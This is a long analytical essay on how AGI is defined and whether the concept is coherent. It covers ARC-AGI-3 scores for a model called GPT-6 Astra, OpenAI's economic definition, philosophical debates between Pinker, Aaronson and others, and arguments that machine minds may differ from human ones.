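The score measures much less than Chollet's definition covers. It counts only moves in the game, so a system can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. The score also leaves out what the system learned before the game began, whereas Chollet's definition counts earlier experience. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching people's efficiency doesn't establish what ability to adapt the system has. A system could finish a level quickly because it worked out the rules or because the level resembled something it had seen.

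### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but it gives no test for this. A test could weight every occupation by the total wages it pays, then check whether AI outperforms people in occupations that make up more than half of the total.

The definition is appealing because it concerns jobs, and many people care about AGI because of what it might do to theirs. But what people will pay for is a poor guide to what takes intelligence. Looking after children, for example, is a paid job only if they are someone else's. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. A new law could therefore change whether a system counted as an AGI, even if the system stayed the same.

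AI itself could also change which work is valuable. Copying books by hand was skilled work until printing made it almost worthless. If AI does the same to translation or bookkeeping, those jobs will make up a smaller share of the economy, and a system that excels at them will seem further from AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a version of the definition that avoids this by always using the list of jobs as it stood in 2025.

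The charter is also unclear about whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. If physical work does count, a system that could do every office job perfectly might still not qualify.

### The case that AGI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AGI is already here. All four work at the University of California San Diego, and Chen and Danks are philosophers. They informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They decline to give an exact definition (Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026) and work from clear cases instead. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

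Much of their argument is about what general intelligence doesn't require. In an account for the university, Erika Johnson lists four things:

- Perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own field.
- Mastery of everything, because no human being has it.
- A human way of thinking, because the brain is only one possible design.
- Superintelligence, because nobody expects people to surpass people.

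They then look for three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. In a 2025 experiment at their university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and his co-authors conclude that language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

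Chen and his co-authors take the opposite view to Chollet on learning, because they are asking what a system can do now and he is asking what it could soon learn to do. They write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is just as good at chess as one who needed a single year. That is true, but Chollet would expect the faster learner to be better at the next game they both took up.

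They also mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people. According to a comment by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call it "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. So their argument doesn't answer LeCun, and it isn't meant to. Chen says that language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do, which LeCun could accept and conclude that neither has it.

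In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour can't be enough. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossibly large. Even for messages of 100 characters drawn from 30 symbols, it would need about 10^148 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence.

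He is right about that, but Chen and his co-authors treat behaviour as evidence, not as a guarantee. The table is also a poor rival explanation for what a language model does, since no computer could hold it. Maudlin's point about evidence is more persuasive. We know that another person who answers well has a brain like ours, whereas we know that engineers built the language model and trained it on human writing. It would be unreasonable to ignore that difference when we infer what produces the answers.

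Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that language models calculate which text is likely to come next, and that this is a sufficient explanation of what they do, so we don't need to suppose they are intelligent. But explaining how something works doesn't usually show that it isn't intelligent. If neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent.

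The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the informal definition is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. He thinks intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another, and that computers only imitate this. If he or Maudlin is right, a machine could do every job people do without being intelligent. It would still meet the definitions of OpenAI and of Morris and colleagues, which concern only what a system can do, and it would have the same effect on jobs as an intelligent machine.

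### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week after the model's release, the AGI Society compared public evidence about Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

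The difference comes from how the testers connected the model to the games. A program called a harness sends the model the state of the game in a series of separate requests and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries only its own written notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

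With the Standard harness, Astra repeatedly lost its train of thought and had only its notes to go on. It might have to work things out again, and it lost anything it hadn't thought worth writing down. The other measurements fit this explanation. On games that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as much text with the adapter and was more than three times as fast. When the testers turned its reasoning effort down from the maximum to low, its score with the Standard harness fell from 62.7% to 17.5%, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

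ARC Prize reports both scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions. But the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

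Astra was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set that the foundation uses for such evaluations. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a human therefore depends on which resource we count.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and doing well at a few dozen games is only some evidence of that ability.

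Here is how Astra does on the other definitions:

| Standard for AGI | Evidence about Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors: broad and strong abilities, judged as we judge people | They thought that earlier models already qualified | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten abilities | No published score (GPT-5 had 57%) | Not shown |
| Morris and colleagues: median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Many strong results, but no agreed list of tasks | Can't say without a list |
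| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Beats the typical person at ARC-AGI-3 with one of two harnesses | Not shown |
| OpenAI: outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown |

The last two figures come from benchmarks of professional work and computer use. They aren't shares of the economy, so 59.3% doesn't mean that Astra can do most jobs. Astra still fails at many of the practical tasks in these benchmarks, although it scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

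The verdicts differ mostly because the definitions set different standards, for example on memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which was enough to rule it out under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, however well it did elsewhere. Chen and his co-authors could reply with an argument made by a commenter on Daily Nous, who compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome. These people have severe trouble forming new memories, but the commenter doubts that they lack general intelligence.

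Astra makes the question harder. OpenAI says that in Codex, its programming tool, Astra can keep notes on a long task and search earlier parts of its work. Anyone scoring Astra would have to decide whether this is long-term memory or more like the diary of a person with amnesia. That decision could change Astra's score by up to ten points. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

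The AGI Society also included a test by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. They set ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks.

He may have been out of date. In 2022, Marcus had proposed five such tasks, including converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had used Astra to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society rightly notes that a stronger internal model had found the proof, so the discovery isn't evidence about Astra. Another task was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a language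 model can't attempt without a robot.

None of the definitions gives a clear "no" for Astra, and only Chen and his co-authors' standard gives a clear "yes". But people could find most of the missing answers. Anyone can use Hendrycks and colleagues' questions, and researchers could agree on a list of tasks for the Levels of AGI. The definitions would probably still give different answers, but each answer would be definite.

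### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks that humans can't do but that have "utility". They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They argue briefly that this definition meets all three of their tests, but each claim is open to question.

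They say that SAI is feasible because the system only has to be able to learn each task, not do all of them at once. That helps, but the definition is still much harder to meet than Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, which has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. An SAI has to be able to beat people at every task, including physical ones, and also learn things that no person can do. Read literally, this is impossible, because many people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, for instance, and no machine could play it better. The paper's summary covers only "anything important that we can do", which avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide what is important.

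SAI passes the consistency test because its name doesn't include the word "general". But Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could pass too if they only renamed their goal "educated-adult-level AI". SAI also covers a wider range of tasks than any of the human-centred definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. If someone built an SAI and gave it time to learn, most people would call it an AGI.

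Speed of learning is harder to assess than it sounds, because speed can mean several things. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned in fewer actions than people did, but at much greater expense. Goldfeder and colleagues also object to using human performance to measure progress. But an SAI has to exceed humans, so we can't tell whether a system is an SAI without measuring how well humans do.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition, SAI, would require at least as many, since it covers everything people can do and more. They added the condition about utility to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, but they admit that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument.

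Whether anyone could apply the definition depends largely on what "utility" means. If it means economic value, SAI inherits the problems with OpenAI's definition, such as what to do about unpaid work. If it means whatever society agrees is useful, the list of tasks that count will change whenever opinion does. Suppose a machine could learn to identify any bat by its call but could never learn to predict earthquakes. Whether that failure counted against it would depend on how useful people thought earthquake prediction was. People may have little idea in advance how useful a task would be if no human can do it.

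## Is a concept without an agreed definition empty?

Researchers could give an AI system every proposed test and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because their definitions set different standards. People have never agreed on a definition of "game" either, and nobody doubts that there are games. Some critics conclude from the disagreement over AGI that the term refers to nothing, so they need a further argument, and three of them use comparisons. Pinker compares AGI with a general machine, and the machine learning professor Neil Lawrence compares it with a general vehicle. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence with phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed in.

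### General machines and general vehicles

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked Pinker what he meant by calling AGI incoherent. Pinker answered that intelligence is a "gadget" that solves certain problems in certain environments, but people treat it as a kind of magic. He added that we may not need AGI, whether or not the idea is coherent, because specialised machines are much more efficient than one machine that could both fly people across the Atlantic and do brain surgery.

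Such a machine would be strange to build, but it wouldn't be contradictory. The charity Orbis already flies an aeroplane with an operating theatre on board, although human surgeons do the operating. Pinker's example gives a reason not to want a general machine, but it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

A reader called Ilay made a similar point about strength in a comment on *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a July 2022 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. We could give people a single score for strength by testing their grip and muscles, but the score would mean little for a jackhammer. We still easily understand the idea of a "superstrong machine" that beats people at every physical task. Ilay thinks we could build one, and that nobody has because it would be difficult and there is little money in it.

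Lawrence, who teaches at Cambridge, told Koetsier in *AGI* that asking for an artificial general intelligence is like asking for an artificial general vehicle. He thinks it is absurd to ask whether that would be a bicycle, a pickup truck or a spy plane until we know what the vehicle is for. A bicycle is best for keeping fit on the way to work, and a spy plane is best for outrunning Soviet missiles. The designs also conflict, because a vehicle that carries more weighs more, which makes it slower.

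This would be a good objection if AGI had to be the best possible system for every task, but a general system doesn't have to be the best at any of them. A van is a more general vehicle than a racing car because it can carry furniture, passengers or a week's shopping, even if other vehicles carry each of these better. Lawrence himself complains that people want all intelligence to be like a Ferrari, when society mostly needs vans.

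He also describes a conflict within intelligence. Some people plan and others improvise. Improvising works better when a task is full of surprises, but people have to choose an approach before they know how many surprises there will be. This is a better argument than the one about vehicles because it concerns minds directly. Like Gopnik's argument about children, though, it shows only that no mind is best in every situation. Many people can do both, such as planning a holiday and then improvising when the train is cancelled.

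Lawrence accepts that intelligence has some general principles, just as many kinds of vehicle have wheels and engines. He says the field of machine learning would not exist without them.

### General-purpose computers

Computers are an obvious problem for Pinker's comparison because they are general machines. Aaronson imagines telling a nineteenth-century sceptic about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask why anyone would combine such different abilities when each is hard enough alone. Aaronson thinks this would have been sound advice for engineers with a century of work ahead of them, but a bad argument that the device was incoherent.

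Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, gave Pinker the example of a washing machine. Fifty years ago, its electronics could do nothing except run the machine. Manufacturers now use a general-purpose chip, because programming one is cheaper than designing a special circuit. Pinker replied that the chip would be a poor choice for playing video games. Deutsch agreed that some hardware will always be specialised, especially the parts that deal with the outside world, but he thought the underlying computation could still be general.

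Computers can be general in a way that vehicles can't because their abilities depend mostly on their programs. No vehicle can be both heavy and light, but a laptop can store a chess program and a payroll program without either making the other worse. Pinker thinks intelligence consists of algorithms, so on his view a computer is a closer comparison than an aeroplane. In the conversation Walker recorded, Pinker granted that a universal Turing machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby, but he objected that this doesn't help anyone build such a machine. Deutsch agreed and said the main thing missing is the knowledge needed to write the programs.

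The comparison with computers is also weaker here. A computer can do anything someone has worked out how to program it to do, but an AGI would have to work out much of this for itself. Laptops therefore show that a general machine is a coherent idea, but not that a machine can learn in a general way.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models already had general intelligence. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Earlier machines, such as the differential analyser, each handled one kind of problem. ENIAC could follow instructions in order, repeat them, and choose what to do next according to its results, so it could handle many kinds. Later computers improved on its low speed, poor reliability and very small memory, but ENIAC was already general.

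Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models are general in a similar way, because people can describe a new task to them in ordinary words. For example, someone could invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow", and ask a model for more. Unlike a narrow system, the model doesn't need an engineer to prepare it for this task.

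Computers, however, become general at a sharp threshold, Turing-completeness, and nobody has proved that intelligence has one. A working computer follows its program exactly, whereas a language model will accept almost any request but may carry it out badly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly allow for this by describing general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no matter.

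The ENIAC comparison is therefore a good answer to the claim that a machine must be excellent to be general. It is weaker evidence that the language models of 2023 had crossed a definite line. The vehicle comparison is more useful for deciding what to build, because running a large general model can waste money when a small program would do the job just as well.

### Is general intelligence like phlogiston?

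In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They thought a candle in a closed jar went out because the air had absorbed all the phlogiston it could hold. But metals get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier explained both facts better by showing that burning materials combine with oxygen from the air.

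Vallor wrote on Bluesky in October 2025 that general intelligence is an outdated concept that "does not refer to anything real", and that a richer scientific account can better explain whatever it explained. The post appears in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025). In the abstract of a talk for the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor also challenges the concept's coherence and compares it to the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light waves.

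These comparisons don't support the charge of incoherence. The phlogiston theory made sense, so chemists could test it by weighing metals, which they wouldn't have needed to do if it had contradicted itself. If general intelligence is like phlogiston, then it is a coherent but false idea, and we need evidence to show that.

How similar AGI is to phlogiston depends on what we use the concept of AGI for. Phlogiston was supposed to be the hidden cause of burning. After chemists gave it up, they still called wood flammable, because "flammable" describes what wood does without explaining why. Most definitions of AGI likewise describe what a system can do, and would still apply if its abilities came from a hundred separate mechanisms.

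Vallor's comparison works better against using general intelligence as an explanation. Saying that a model is good at both law and programming because it has a lot of general intelligence doesn't explain how the model works. Pinker similarly warns against thinking of intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff" that comes in different amounts.

A post on the physics blog 4gravitons was sympathetic to much of Vallor's argument but replied that AGI is an economic term. If that is right, AGI is a term like "labour-saving", which applies to both washing machines and tractors without implying that they contain the same substance.

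### What Pinker and Aaronson would accept as a test

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange about whether general intelligence is a coherent concept. Pinker thought most descriptions of AGI were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem. He wanted a criterion for intelligence before judging whether any particular system had it.

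Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster, so that a year of Einstein's thinking would take it less than nine hours. If it started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of other great scientists and artists, and said that almost anyone would call such a group superintelligent. The example doesn't settle whether engineers can build such a group.

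Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not think that reaching that opinion in seconds would be superintelligent. He also argued that extra speed helps little when the size of a search grows exponentially. If each extra symbol doubles the number of possible theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten symbols longer. Experiments also take time, however fast a scientist thinks.

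Aaronson replied that he had first assumed an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and only then made it faster. His reply seems right. As Pinker argued, the need for experiments limits what a sped-up Einstein could achieve, but a reader, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that the theories Einstein started from were available by 1862. A fast enough thinker could have reached special relativity 43 years early without waiting for new experiments.

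The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a better objection. He expected that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms would produce thousands of mediocre papers. He therefore doubted that speed has much to do with genius, and thought we can't be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered. But Aaronson's example doesn't depend on further discoveries, because an AI that produced relativity in a week would already be doing something no human can.

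Pinker also argued that intelligence depends on the goal and the surroundings, since a basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. Andrew Gauthier, another reader, replied that the same player can devise a strategy for either set of rules, drive a car and look after children. People usually use the word "intelligent" for the person who devises the strategies, and that person can be good at many games even if a particular strategy suits only one.

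In July, Aaronson and Pinker found that they had been using "coherent" differently. Aaronson uses it to mean roughly that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. Pinker wrote that we could define a superintelligence and would recognise one, just as we would recognise Superman, but that this doesn't make the idea coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable". He also objected to Aaronson's standard because someone could claim that they would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and its constant distance from the centre.

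| | Could we recognise one? | Could one exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Square circle | Disputed | No, because the description contradicts itself |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No, because physics rules it out |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Pinker doubts it, and Aaronson sees no reason why not |

So Pinker's claim is about what could exist, and "incoherent" is a misleading word for it. He was probably making the same claim seven months later in his interview with the Harvard Gazette. 4gravitons' *Einstein-Years* (2022) instead interprets him as saying that superintelligence is too vague and broad to expect of an AI.

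The remaining disagreement was about engineering. Aaronson argued that the width of the birth canal and the body's supply of energy limited the size of the human brain, so the brain is unlikely to be close to the limits physics allows. He suggested another test, a mind that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Pinker compared such predictions with the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people expected in the 1960s, which nobody built because they would have been very difficult to make and hardly worth having. The same may turn out to be true of superintelligence, but that would not make the concept empty, since the idea of a nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner is clear even though nobody built one.

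### How words work without agreed definitions

Philosophers have described several ways a word can be useful even if nobody can define it exactly, and these ways have different consequences for AGI.

The standard example of vagueness is a heap of sand. Ten thousand grains can make a heap, and taking one grain away never seems to turn a heap into something else. If we repeat this step 9,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the argument and still think heaps exist. A critic could argue just as unconvincingly that an AGI would still be an AGI if it lost one minor skill, and so on until it could do no more than a pocket calculator.

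Vagueness can still make a word useless for a particular purpose. If every pile on a building site had between five and ten grains, workers told to "bring me the heaps" wouldn't know which piles to bring. The term "AGI" may have this problem now. A calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that could do everything people can do clearly would be one, but the systems people argue about lie in between.

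Ludwig Wittgenstein used games to show that a word doesn't need a single feature common to everything it covers. Some games, such as throwing a ball against a wall, have no winner, and others, such as patience, have only one player. Games are alike in the way members of a family are, where some share a nose and others share a walk. If AGI is a concept of this kind, Pinker is wrong to demand a criterion before anyone uses the word, and Chen and his co-authors are reasonable to start from clear cases. But everything resembles everything else in some way, so people still have to argue about which resemblances matter.

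Gallie gave democracy in 1956 as one example of an essentially contested concept, one that people use to praise as well as describe. Some people care most about a majority's power to remove its government, others about every citizen's equal chance to hold office, and others about taking part in political life. More facts about a country won't settle which of these makes it more democratic. But an absolute monarchy with no elections fails on all three, so the word isn't empty.

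Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that privacy and fairness are contested in the same way. Two admissions policies, for example, can each be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Suppose 100 people apply to a university from each of two towns, and 50 are qualified in one town but only 20 in the other. Admitting exactly the qualified applicants gives the towns different success rates. Making the rates equal means turning away some qualified applicants or admitting some unqualified ones.

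Intelligence also seems to combine description with praise. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls it a "thick concept", the philosophical term for one that both describes and evaluates, like cruelty or bravery. If so, better tests won't end the argument about AGI. Gallie's further condition is that the people arguing must recognise a shared example. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI meets it. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that it is general. Without a shared example, the two sides may be talking about different things, as when one person uses "bank" for the side of a river and another uses it for a place to keep money. In that case, they could end the argument by using two different words.

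Some words name what philosophers call natural kinds, which are groups that exist in nature whether or not anyone has noticed them. People talked about gold for thousands of years before chemists discovered that every gold atom has 79 protons. They had no correct definition, but they were talking about something real, and they could be wrong about a particular lump. If general intelligence is like gold, scientists may one day discover what it is, and it would be premature to settle the definition now. It could also be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. Or it could be like weeds, which have no common chemistry or ancestry. A plant counts as a weed only because it grows where a gardener doesn't want it, but gardeners still find the word useful. An economic definition would make AGI a term like "weed", because what counts as AGI would depend on what people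 want to pay for.

The remaining option is to replace the word. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended exchanging a loose everyday concept for a more exact one that serves the same purpose better, as physicists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends this approach for AGI. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist who commented on the June exchange, suggested "useful general intelligence", meaning a system that would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with jobs that people can do remotely. Someone would still have to list the professions and decide how to judge the work. But finding a better replacement wouldn't mean that the old word was empty. People who said "warm" were noticing something real about temperature, whereas scientists abandoned phlogiston because no such substance existed.

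### Getting closer to an ambiguous goal

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Both are clear enough as goals from far away but become ambiguous as you get closer. Someone driving from New York can follow much the same route for most of the way to San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. She has to choose between them only near the end, but the Bay Area was still a meaningful destination before then.

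This explains how people could use the term for twenty years without much trouble and then disagree sharply about GPT-6 Astra. In 2005, no system came close to meeting any of the usual definitions, so it hardly mattered which one a researcher meant.

A sceptic's best answer is that the Bay Area is a single place, but AGI may not be a single goal. Someone leaving Chicago for Springfield has to know whether she wants the one to the south-west in Illinois or the one far to the east in Massachusetts. The goals people call AGI might be just as far apart. A company that wants a machine to do most paid work could train it on examples of every job. A researcher who wants a machine that learns as efficiently as a child might think, as LeCun does, that this approach leads in the wrong direction.

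Progress so far gives Irving some support. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on most of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. But it was no better at storing long-term memories, and language models have done much less for physical work than for office work. As with the general factor, scores could rise together just because developers work on many abilities at once. The parts of AGI that companies have worked on look like towns in the same region. It is much less clear whether learning from little experience and working with one's hands are nearby too.

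### Does the term do harm?

A concept can be perfectly coherent and still do harm. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" for researchers, which they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they have the same goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals make it hard to say what result would count against a claim. One group of researchers, for example, presented a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination".
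- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what is worth doing as if it were purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence in this group.
- Goal lottery: luck or money decides which goals people pursue. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because suitable computer chips happened to be available.
- Generality debt: the longer developers put off deciding what a flexible tool is for, the harder the decisions become. It is also difficult to test a system under normal operating conditions if it is supposed to work in all conditions.
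- Normalised exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts in other fields, have little say in its goals. Few universities can afford the computing power that large companies use.

There is good evidence that these problems exist, but it is harder to show that the idea of AGI makes them worse. One of the examples of exclusion is photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after people first reported it. But this was narrow image recognition, not an attempt to build AGI. Researchers with modest aims also commonly chase high benchmark scores. To measure the effect of pursuing AGI, someone would have to compare groups that pursue it with similar groups that don't.

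Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They grant that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus by setting out the disagreements openly, and that other attempts might also succeed. They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because people usually like AGI for giving the whole field a single aim, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to have many. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that careful definitions won't prevent hype.

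They suggest that if researchers must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed, so their case can't rest on vagueness alone. They could say that it is better to argue about what benefits people than about what counts as intelligent, and that researchers already have good ways to find out whether a tool meets its users' needs.

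Hanna and Bender's complaint that companies choose definitions to suit their finances also doesn't show that AGI is an incoherent idea. The reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft ties AGI to $100 billion in profits, which is much more precise than most definitions because an accountant could check whether a company had met it. That definition also most obviously serves the companies' interests, so making a term precise doesn't stop people from using it for their own ends.

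Vagueness does make this easier, because a company can announce AGI under whichever definition it has met. The announcement might raise its share price or bring a regulation into force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a company's own definition with a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it. The standard might be good, but we would want somebody else to check. The paper suggests asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system has met it, and who can change it.

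Lawrence also objects to the term's history. He traces "general intelligence" to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who he says wanted to support Francis Galton's theory that intelligence is a single quantity like height. Galton was the founder of eugenics, and Lawrence likens today's fear of falling behind China to the old fear that Britain would fall behind Germany. This history is a reason to be careful about how people use the concept, but it can't show that the concept is incoherent. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, which scientists of every political view now use. More practically, Lawrence worries that the concept misleads governments and shifts power from teachers, doctors and lawyers to people with a simplistic view of intelligence.

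Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, similarly argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. For the Santa Fe talk, Vallor proposed that leaders ask which capabilities people and the planet need but don't yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive. They could ask this whether or not AGI is a coherent idea, just as a city can work out which bus routes it needs without defining a general vehicle.

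## Why might machine minds differ from human minds?

People who reject the term AGI can still ask what intelligent machines will be like. Kelly (2015) wrote in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us. Writers have defended this view with arguments about the number of possible minds, hardware, communication, bodies, evolution and the mathematics of learning. These arguments support different conclusions, because a machine could differ from us in its origin, internal workings, abilities or motives.

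### The space of possible minds

The space of minds that Karpathy imagines is an older idea than language models. The philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) takes the phrase to also cover extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Humans are a single species that reproduces sexually, so their brains can't differ much in design. Two AIs don't have to share a design at all. Yudkowsky suggested that they might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least use the same molecular machine to supply their cells with energy.

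The space of possible minds is certainly large. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 different descriptions that are a trillion bits long, a number with about 300 billion digits. Most of them describe nothing that works, but even a tiny fraction would be a huge number of minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many. That alone doesn't show that minds vary much, because two copies of a program that have memorised different numbers count as different software, and we could list such copies forever.

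Even if most possible minds are unlike ours, it doesn't follow that an AI will almost certainly be unlike us, because engineers don't pick minds at random. There are far more ways to fill a page with random letters than with sentences, yet nearly every page in a library contains sentences. In a discussion that MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, opened on LessWrong about Yudkowsky's argument, a reader called stcredzero asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that people could discover or invent in the near future. We can't work out how many of those AIs would resemble us by counting all possible minds.

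Yudkowsky himself drew a more careful conclusion, that we should avoid generalising about all minds. There are so many possible minds that any claim about all of them probably has an exception. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will get bored or want revenge because a person would, and an equally good reason not to assume that every machine mind will be alien to us. The range of possible minds shows that machines could differ from us in their workings, abilities and motives, but it doesn't make any of these differences likely.

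### Different hardware

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that a mind's material affects how it thinks:

1. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory.
2. Real minds have limited time and memory, and thinking too slowly can be fatal.
3. What a mind can do quickly depends on what it is made of.
4. So minds made of very different materials will think differently.

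He adds that a machine would have to be made of something very like human tissue to think much as a human does. Engineers might grow artificial brains from human neurons, but he expects that to be expensive, and pregnancy already produces a human brain in nine months.

Hardware affects which methods work well. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so in the half-second it takes to recognise a face, a brain can go through only a few hundred steps one after another. It can still recognise the face because billions of neurons work at the same time. An ordinary computer processor can take billions of steps per second but does only a few things at once, so a different method may suit it better.

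But a machine doesn't have to use the method that suits it best. A machine fast enough to run the brain's method in real time could think as we do. Lawrence (2019), in *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, estimated that simulating a brain would take a computer as large as the one Britain's national weather service was using at the time. Kelly argues in his essay that a simulation of every molecule in a body would run more slowly than the body itself. He is probably right, but thinking may not depend on every molecule.

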